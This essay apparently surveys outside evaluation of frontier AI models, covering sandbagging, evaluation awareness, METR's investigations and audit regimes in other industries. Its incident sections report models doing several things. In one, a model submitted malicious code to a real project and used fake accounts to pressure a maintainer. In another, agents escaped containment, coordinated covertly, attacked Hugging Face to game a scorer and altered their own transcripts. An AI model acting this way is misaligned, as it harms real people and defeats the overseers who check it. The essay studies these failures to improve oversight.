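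Tests of safeguards have a similar problem. AISI's experts found a single method that got past GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards on all the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. They used Codex to build a harness that kept applying the method throughout a long task. Someone who only typed requests into a chat window might have concluded the safeguards were much stronger. Testers can also exaggerate the danger if they spend far more than any plausible attacker would.

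AISI acknowledged in its early guidance that its elicitation fell well short of what a motivated attacker might achieve. In the bioweapon case, the auditor should therefore treat a low score as a lower bound on what the model can do, especially if the testers had little time or the score was still rising when they stopped.

### One success or many

In some tests, a model gets several tries and passes if it succeeds once. That makes sense for dangerous abilities, because an attacker may need to succeed only once, but it is a poor measure of reliability. A model that succeeds on 70% of independent tries has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, but only a 17% chance of succeeding all five times.

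Testers cannot tell how reliable a model is from a high score on single tries. Suppose a model answers 97% of easy questions correctly on a single try. If it has the same 3% chance of a slip on every try at every question, it will get only about 86% of the questions right five times in a row. If it always fails the same 3% of questions, it will get the other 97% right every time. Testers have to repeat the questions to tell these two cases apart.

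An auditor needs to know whether a single example can establish a claim or whether the behavior must hold every time. One success is enough to show that a model can plan an attack. A high average on single tries is weak support for the claim that a model refuses to help with bioweapons, because the model has to refuse every time, however the request is worded.

### Models that recognise a test

A model shows *evaluation awareness* when it recognises that someone is testing it. If it behaves better as a result, the test will make it look safer than it is. If it expects a high score to lead to restrictions, it may underperform on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

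Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging by letting it know that a high score might lead the developer to remove its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered 100% of the questions correctly in two versions of the test and 99.6% in another. But in 52% of the samples, Apollo found at least moderate signs in the model's reasoning that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the samples without this pressure. In its playbook, OpenAI presents the high scores as reassuring but the signs of suspicion as a reason for caution.

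Suppose, as a made-up example, that a badly aligned model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it believes are real, and never when it recognises a test. An auditor runs 100 independent tests. If the model recognises 52 of them, it has only a 0.6% chance of getting through all 100 without misbehaving. If it recognises 95, the chance rises to 59%. An auditor with many different tests can therefore manage partial awareness, but a model that recognises nearly all of the tests can defeat the audit.

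A model may recognize tests more often than it says so. Thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.6 did better than its predecessor on a measure of how often it mentions being in a test, but further analysis suggested that it could often tell tests from real use without mentioning it. METR (2026) recommended investigating this more deeply in its March 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report on the model. OpenAI's measurements for GPT-6 Astra have a similar problem, because they count cases in which the model reasons about how people will grade or monitor it only when the model writes that reasoning down.

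Written reasoning is also becoming weaker evidence in general. In December 2026, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that the most capable models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning as a source of evidence.

### The July 2026 incident

Evaluation awareness can also give a model an excuse for behaving badly. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a testing system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), AISI then reviewed 122 runs of one hacking exercise with several models. It found 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, spread across ten runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

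AISI's exercise required Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as it normally did then, and that the model was running without the usual cyber safeguards. The model went beyond the exercise in nine of its 43 runs. AISI (2026) found that, in the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI accepted that its design choices had partly enabled the behaviour.

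Mythos 5 had reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. If it had good grounds for this, the incident might be an honest mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) checked whether it did in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the scenario in a simulation. The model again frequently concluded that its targets weren't real, and gave invalid reasons. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, though Mythos 5 was the clearest case.

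One weakness of the replays is that their targets really were simulated. A model that attacks in a replay might have held back if it had believed that someone would get hurt. But the original attack was on a real person, and a model that accepts bad reasons for thinking people aren't real could do so again after release. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model mentions a simulation in its reasoning.

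Claude models had made the same mistake in four earlier incidents, with better reason. Anthropic reported in September that testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also mentioned more often that they were in a test. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). This is hard to settle from the replays, because either explanation would account for fewer attacks.

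### Making tests harder to recognise and easier to judge

One response is to make tests more realistic. Anthropic added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents to its alignment tests for Opus 5.5. AISI has suggested taking prompts from recorded conversations between AI systems and the kind of user an evaluation is meant to imitate. But realism can be dangerous in hacking tests. Live internet access made the July exercise more like a real attack, and also let Mythos 5 reach a real maintainer. AISI no longer allows internet access by default, and Zero Energy ran without it.

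Auditors with white-box access could also look inside the model for signs that it recognizes a test. They could record its activations during known tests and ordinary use, train a probe to tell the two apart, and apply it to a new test. They could then steer the model away from the "test" pattern and see whether it behaves worse. However, the probe might only learn that tests have tidier formatting, and steering can change more than the auditor intends, as it did in AuditBench. Evaluators with only API access can't use these methods.

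OpenAI's May 2026 playbook proposes reporting standards. Evaluators should first state what kind of claim they are testing, because each kind needs a different setup. To find out what a model can do, they should use the strongest setup a capable user could plausibly build. To test safeguards, they should use the strongest plausible attack. To compare models, they should give each the same tasks, scoring and budget. A report should describe the exact system tested, including its tools and safeguards, and the time and money spent.

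Evaluators should also check whether cheating, refusals, leaked answers, broken tasks or sandbagging distorted the score, and explain how any confirmed cases changed it. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, published a month later, did this for cheating by giving all three estimates. Giving only the 11.3-hour estimate would have hidden most of the uncertainty.

OpenAI has an interest in how outsiders test its models, and its playbook asks them to always run at least a baseline test with Codex, its own product. That is reasonable, since many users will work with the model through Codex, but it makes evaluators more dependent on the company they are evaluating. OpenAI also says in a footnote that the playbook doesn't try to resolve how outsiders should test for misalignment. This is a large gap, because evaluation awareness undermines misalignment tests the most.

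## Investigations with deep access to a company

In the tests described so far, outsiders mostly saw a model and whatever its developer chose to send with it. In 2026 a few outsiders had much more access. They read the written reasoning of unreleased models, worked on site at OpenAI and Anthropic, and questioned the companies' researchers. METR did nearly all of this work, so its reports are the main evidence of how useful such access is.

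### The internal models of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* resulted from a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast it was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public details METR could publish, and METR wrote one public report on all four. The exercise assessed companies, not individual models, and METR didn't tie it to any release date.

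METR investigated whether a company's own AI agents could start a *rogue deployment*, a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means (what harm the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could get past the safeguards). It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially within months.

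Outsiders couldn't have reached this conclusion by testing released models, because it depends on what runs inside the companies and who monitors it. Some of the evidence came from even closer access. A METR staff member had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and, according to METR, found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported that a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI had also found new vulnerabilities. Both companies had strong reasons to look for such vulnerabilities themselves, so this is fairly good evidence that an outsider can find problems that a company has missed.

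The four companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements. But until a company had approved the use of its private information, it could leave the pilot silently and for any reason, so a fifth company could have started and dropped out without readers knowing.

Companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR disclosed these changes only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. The report therefore omits some details that supported its key claims without telling the reader. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so the report doesn't show which of the four companies monitors its agents least well. METR explains that its work depends on good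 relationships with the companies, and says the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI then invited three outsiders to investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they learned in six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits.

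OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend them for release?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate?
7. Did the test itself contribute to the behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question. It is a fair one, though it is also the one most likely to produce an excuse.

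Everything else was out of scope, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how training had produced the behaviour. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July. The investigators did not examine the agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training from May, or their continued compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July, both of which OpenAI had reported publicly.

The investigators used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They had to ask OpenAI for data because they could not search its systems themselves. They also couldn't query the main model in the incident, an unreleased research model that made up about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and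 it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning in the public report, compared with over 100 in the private version.

Even on these terms, the investigators established that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

The agents' reasoning also suggested why they attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. They had worked out the answers it required, but they believed it would also read their transcripts to check how they had got them. They seem to have attacked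 Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never set up the transcript check, so the agents could have passed by submitting their answers. An investigator who saw only the damage at Hugging Face could hardly have guessed any of this.

The original plan allowed only two days for the whole investigation, but the investigators needed return visits to learn how widely agents had joined the attack. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. That sample tended to leave out agents that hadn't taken part, so it couldn't show how many there were. The investigators pointed out gaps in the data in their draft reports, and OpenAI invited them back. On the third visit it gave them 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board. To check whether the set was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages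 from the board at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They estimated that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the messages. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started, over 90% quickly joined in.

The agents under investigation had been trying to falsify their own transcripts, though auditors usually worry about tampering by the company. At least 7% of the transcripts contained altered entries. All the alterations the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot, but they couldn't rule out others that were harder to detect.

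The second weakness was the amount of text. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had AI agents read most of them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the other model in the attack. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The investigators didn't catch the model lying, but they weren't confident that they would have.

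### OpenAI's own account

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* came out on the same day, 26 August, and has a broader scope. OpenAI investigated why its safeguards had failed and how to prevent a recurrence, and it hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to an internal research prototype that it never intended to release, which is consistent with the investigators' figure of 95%.

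Agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than it looks, because both depend on OpenAI's data and OpenAI used the outsiders' work in its own analysis. The outsiders did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside the scope of their work. Readers therefore have an independent account of what the agents did and why, but must rely on OpenAI's statements and whatever CrowdStrike validated to learn why the safeguards failed. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) also points to matters that OpenAI still hadn't disclosed.

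The day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR published a description of what a thorough investigation would need. According to the news site The Decoder, METR wanted investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents. It also suggested *ablation tests*, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see how the model's behaviour changes. The August investigation included neither, so investigators couldn't tell where the behaviour came from, which a developer needs to know before training the next model.

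The investigators also admit they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and METR acknowledges that this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but readers cannot tell what a less tactful version would have emphasised.

### What Anthropic found while preparing for METR

OpenAI's disclosure of the attack in July prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 transcripts from its own cybersecurity tests, and Anthropic reported three incidents on 30 July. Staff noticed a fourth incident only while gathering transcripts for METR. It dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

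Anthropic's wider search, of about 481 million transcripts, found all four incidents again, but four is a small sample. A search that caught only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about one time in twenty. The search may also be better at finding incidents its designers already knew about than unknown ones.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. After a longer analysis, Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable contrary evidence, and that it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models said. It now considers the behaviour misaligned. The first explanation was more comfortable for a developer, and readers had no independent evidence for it.

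METR agreed to investigate all four incidents, on broader terms than it had at OpenAI. It gets transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The first agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had its deepest access for a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Between 12 August and 29 October, a METR team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time employees held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team also saw the benchmark scores of unreleased models and data on training runs, computing power, headcount and AI use.

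METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The public part of the argument relies on an index that combines benchmark scores:

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
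|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

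METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though it was very unsure of this.

METR also used this evidence to review the part of Anthropic's August risk report on automated research. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it disagreed with Anthropic about the margin of safety, because it thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

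Cotra (2026) goes further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She thinks Anthropic has already met its policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". In its filing for a stock market listing, the company said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In Cotra's summary, the policy requires that overall progress be, or be about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that the cause plausibly be AI automating research rather than extra computing power or other inputs.

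The public numbers aren't precise enough to settle this, because the main interval, 1.5 to 2.8, includes the threshold of 2. Even if the pace has exactly doubled, attributing 80% of the increase to AI means AI alone would have raised the pace to only about 1.8 times the old rate. Whether that counts as reaching the threshold depends on how the company interprets its rule.

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger change in how research gets done than the difference between 1.8 and 2 may suggest, because progress also depends on computing power, which AI doesn't increase in the same way. In a simple model that gives equal weight to researchers' work and computing for experiments, Cotra estimates that AI would have to speed up the researchers' work by a factor of four to nine to double the overall pace. Anthropic staff informally reported a speed-up of about a factor of 12.

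These findings seem to have surprised METR. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, its team had not expected substantial acceleration. METR's earlier reviews relied on much less evidence, such as a survey of 16 Anthropic staff or the company's internal report alone.

Readers saw much less of the evidence than METR did. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, and it could say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

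Anthropic has a good reason for the redactions. If the redacted pages explain how to do AI research faster, publishing them could increase the risk that METR was assessing. But readers can't check the 80% figure, because the reasons for it are in the redacted part. They have to trust METR's judgement, and METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in this project, hadn't seen the unredacted report either.

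Someone outside both organisations could read the full text without making it public. Mowshowitz wants Congress to demand the full text, by subpoena if necessary. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors publish a summary or redacted version and give the full report to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators.

### How much assurance these investigations give

The four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 offer a way to compare these cases. In outline:

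- **AAL-1** was the best existing practice at the time. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mainly assesses particular systems. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all developers of the most capable models.
- **AAL-2** requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader view of risks across the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
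- **AAL-3** takes still fewer of the company's claims for granted and covers more of its systems and processes.
- **AAL-4** is strong enough to rule out deception by the company that would materially change the result.

The grades in this table are the author's own, based on that outline.

| Investigation | What METR could see | Main limit | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | Internal models and private information from four companies | The companies supplied the information and could leave silently | AAL-1, with some of the breadth of AAL-2 |
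| Hugging Face incident | About 1,300 raw transcripts, the agents' messages, nine researchers | Seven questions, and no access to the main model | AAL-1 |
| Research at Anthropic | Eleven weeks of internal data and interviews | One kind of risk, in one company | Close to AAL-2 |

The Hugging Face investigation gets the lowest grade even though its evidence was in some ways the best. The investigators read raw transcripts and checked for themselves that the set was nearly complete, which is more than most auditors manage. But they learned little about the company beyond one incident, and the grade depends on breadth as well as depth. The study of Anthropic's research is hard to grade because, although METR had a wide view of one subject, readers can't judge from the published report how much of the data METR checked against a second source.

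None of the three comes near AAL-4. The investigators would probably not have noticed if OpenAI had held back transcripts from a message board they didn't know about, though nothing suggests that it did. Three of the people listed on the proposal for the scale work at METR, so the scale also has a connection to the work it is used to grade here.

### Evaluators inside the company

Companies keep training models after an investigation ends. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access close to an employee's. These *embedded evaluators* would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. He committed Anthropic to doing this immediately, whatever other companies did. He compared this to banking, where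 government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun working with METR on an investigation of this kind. Anthropic wants to be publicly accountable, but it can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. Its solution is to let evaluators see the material and publish their reasoned conclusions. It wants the evaluators to be expert and independent, so they should hold no shares in the company. It was also in early talks with other possible evaluators, including Hugging Face.

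Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, says they can use Anthropic's internal tools about as freely as its own risk team can. It adds that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis, although it could veto publication of the review by Jurkovic and colleagues. Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

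Permanent access should help with several problems described above. METR wouldn't have to rely on transcripts selected by someone at the company, or negotiate a third visit to learn that its first sample was incomplete. It could examine a model months before release. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, pointed out that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Repeatability is difficult for embedded evaluators, since nobody outside the company has the access to repeat their work.

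Deep access also creates a security risk, because an evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target. METR disclosed two incidents in August. Attackers stole a key to publicly available models and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

### The dispute over METR's independence

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, without qualification. The essay appeared in September, after Amodei's proposal but before Anthropic described the arrangement in detail. Gyges makes four objections and considers the first the most serious.

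METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to the rules for financial auditors.

METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but disclosure doesn't remove a conflict of interest. Its record is a better defense. It publicly judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, and in November it disagreed with the company about the early warning threshold. This suggests that METR doesn't approve whatever it sees, but it isn't decisive, because a company about to sell shares might welcome a finding that it is improving its products twice as fast as before. METR has also acknowledged, in both the Frontier Risk Report and the Hugging Face investigation,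 that the need for good relationships influenced how it worked, which is close to what Gyges alleges.

METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free tokens, which those companies sell. Gyges also traces some of METR's funding to Coefficient Giving, a large funder of non-profit AI work whose main donors are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR's most recent funding included $10 million from a programme that Coefficient had funded at RAND, a research organisation.

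METR's free tokens are probably less of a worry than its donors. The $400,000 worth that it used at OpenAI is about half a percent of the $71 million in commitments it raised in the six months to August. With that much money, METR doesn't need free tokens to survive, although it does need access to the models. Donors who own part of Anthropic, however, could lose money if METR's findings were bad enough. To deal with such conflicts, Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial relationships and would impose a waiting period on people moving between auditors and AI companies.

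METR had told the press that it employed about 35 people, while Anthropic employs thousands. Gyges believes that only a small fraction of METR's staff work directly on evaluating models. METR can hire with its new money, and AI tools let a small team cover far more material than it could read. The three investigators at OpenAI couldn't have got through a thousand long transcripts in six days without such tools. But the tools were unreliable and ran on a model made by OpenAI, which was under investigation. A team of six can investigate a few important questions well but can't monitor everything that thousands of employees do.

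The comparison with bank supervision fails on authority, and nobody has a good answer to this objection. Embedded evaluators resemble bank supervisors in where they sit and how much they see, but they can't compel anyone to answer a question or delay a release. Bank supervisors work for the government, and a bank can't opt out of supervision. METR's staff know that Anthropic can end their access whenever it likes.

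Outside investigators can publish, which gives them some influence as long as the company values its reputation. If Anthropic expelled METR, METR could announce it, and customers and politicians would ask why. A gradual loss of access would be harder to publicise. Anthropic's staff might take longer to reply, or a new internal tool might not work with METR's accounts, but the arrangement would still look the same from outside.

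## Whether audits change what companies do

Outside evaluators can't compel a developer to act, so their work changes a company's behaviour only if the company decides to respond or a regulator, a customer or a court forces it to. One study has tried to count how often developers of the most capable models act on outside findings. Evidence from hiring software and factory pollution helps explain why companies often don't.

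### What followed 211 adverse findings

The count comes from the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three colleagues published on 18 November 2026. (Casper also led the 2024 paper against relying on black-box audits.) They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 separate findings about the most capable models.

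The researchers classed 211 of the findings as adverse, meaning that each was an empirical result about an identifiable model or developer and described something that might be a credible safety hazard under the developers' own published safety frameworks. Of these findings, 179 also met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company.

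A response had to be a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding. Suppose a university team reports that the bioweapon model helps novices who write to it in Welsh. A new filter for Welsh requests would count as a response if the developer announced it and credited the team, but not if the developer announced only "improved multilingual safeguards".

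This is the study's main weakness, because companies have reasons to fix problems without announcing it. For example, a company that fixed one of the vulnerabilities METR found in its monitoring might not want to describe it to attackers. A company might also prefer not to admit that an outsider found something its own staff missed. If developers privately fixed half of the 154 problems, the true response rate would be 57%, not 14%.

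The count could also be too high, because a company might credit an evaluator for a change it was going to make anyway. Some companies had little time to respond, since a finding from August 2026 was at most three and a half months old when the study came out.

The developers' frameworks are also vague about what counts as a hazard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 of them on 65 criteria, drawing on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Many of the commitments were too vague for a reader to tell whether the company had kept them, so two careful people could disagree about whether a result is adverse under a given framework.

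The Belfer Center researchers conclude only that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in ways outsiders can attribute and verify. The data support that conclusion, which matters even if developers have made many fixes privately, because customers can't rely on a fix that nobody has announced. But it would be wrong to quote the 86% as the share of dangers that companies ignored.

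Governments did little more with the findings, as far as the record shows. The researchers documented some policy uptake for 40 of the 211, and only one case involved binding action.

No developer or evaluator seems to have published a reply by early December. In May, OpenAI had described outside evaluations as additional evidence for claims about a model's critical capabilities and safeguards. A company can sincerely hold that view without committing to act on a bad result.

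### Asking again and testing again

Researchers could reduce the problem of private fixes by asking companies whether they have made any. *Unmitigated?* (2026) examined what the world's largest companies disclose about AI risks. The researchers contacted the 178 companies they had contact details for, so that each could correct the record. The sample left out the leading developers of general-purpose models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. If contacted in the same way, a developer could reply that it had already fixed a problem, though somebody would then have to check.

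The most direct way to check whether an audit changed what companies do is to repeat the test. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a well-known example. Raji and Buolamwini re-tested commercial face-analysis software a year after a published audit called *Gender Shades*, and found that the companies named in the original audit had substantially reduced their errors on darker-skinned women, while a company it hadn't named had not.

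A re-test detects a fix whether or not the company credits anyone for it. The unnamed company's results also make it less likely that the whole industry was improving anyway, although one company is a very small comparison group and may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to the audit. The problem was also easier to act on than most findings about language models, because anyone could see the error rate and that it should be lower.

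According to Brundage and colleagues, developers of the most capable models have fixed some problems that government institutes found. It is harder to establish that a particular finding changed a release. OpenAI says it tightened GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards after AISI's tests, and those tests may have been the reason. But OpenAI also had its own tests and might have tightened the safeguards anyway.

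### A hiring law that let employers decide whether it applied

One way to make companies act is to require audits by law. In July 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial software. Its Local Law 144 covers tools that score or rank job applicants. According to Mayuga (2025), who heads the city department that enforces the law, employers may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants.

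The auditor calculates an *impact ratio* for each group. If a tool advances 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 35/50, or 0.7. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

Between October and November 2023, 155 students looked for the audits and notices as a job seeker would, spending up to half an hour on each employer. *Null Compliance* (2024) gives the results:

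| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

These figures don't prove that 95% of the employers broke the law, mainly because employers could largely decide for themselves whether it applied to them. Some may not have used such tools at all, and others may have sent notices by email or hidden the audit where the students couldn't find it.

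The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. So two employers could use identical software, but if one says its recruiters give interviews equal weight, only the other would need an audit. An outsider can't see how a recruiter weighs a score. The study uses the term *null compliance* for this situation, in which nobody can tell whether an employer without an audit needed one.

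When Consumer Reports wrote to the employers for the researchers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them. One employer, which used such tools elsewhere, said it had stopped using them for jobs in New York to comply. That might have protected applicants from a biased tool or exposed them to biased recruiters, whom nobody has to audit.

The audits that employers published look suspiciously good. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Yet in a companion study, people who work in the auditing industry said that many of the tools on the market, and possibly most, fall short of 0.8. Several auditing firms said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. *Null Compliance* also describes an employer that took down a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may just have stopped using the tool.

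An employer with an unfavorable audit has good financial reasons not to publish it. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, for a single continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and the published audit could be used as evidence.

The city did little to change that calculation. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The department had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department waited for complaints before acting, but three quarters of the comptroller's test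 calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. It has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

A rule for AI developers would have the same weakness if developers could decide for themselves whether their models were dangerous enough to need an audit. Local Law 144 also shows that publication alone is a weak incentive when employers risk legal trouble for publishing a bad result but almost none for publishing nothing. Nobody knows whether the law has reduced discrimination, because researchers can't tell which employers use the tools.

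### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute have to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant normally chooses and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year to measure pollutants in its waste water and smoke. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. But plants could reportedly buy an audit for as little as $200 to $300, less than it cost to take the measurements.

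Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system on 473 plants over two years. They randomly chose about half of the plants for four changes:

- **Assignment.** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- **Central payment.** A common fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. The other plants reported paying about 24,000 on average.
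- **Back-checks.** Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Near the end of the study, the researchers also sent engineers to plants under the old system, without warning the auditors, to test how honest the ordinary audits were. The auditors had reported that 7% of readings for airborne particles were above the legal limit, but the engineers found 59% above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were in a narrow band just below the limit, presumably because a barely legal reading attracts less attention than a very low one.

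Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported readings as legal 29 percentage points more often than the engineers did. Under the new system, the gap was about five points. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from better firms joining it.

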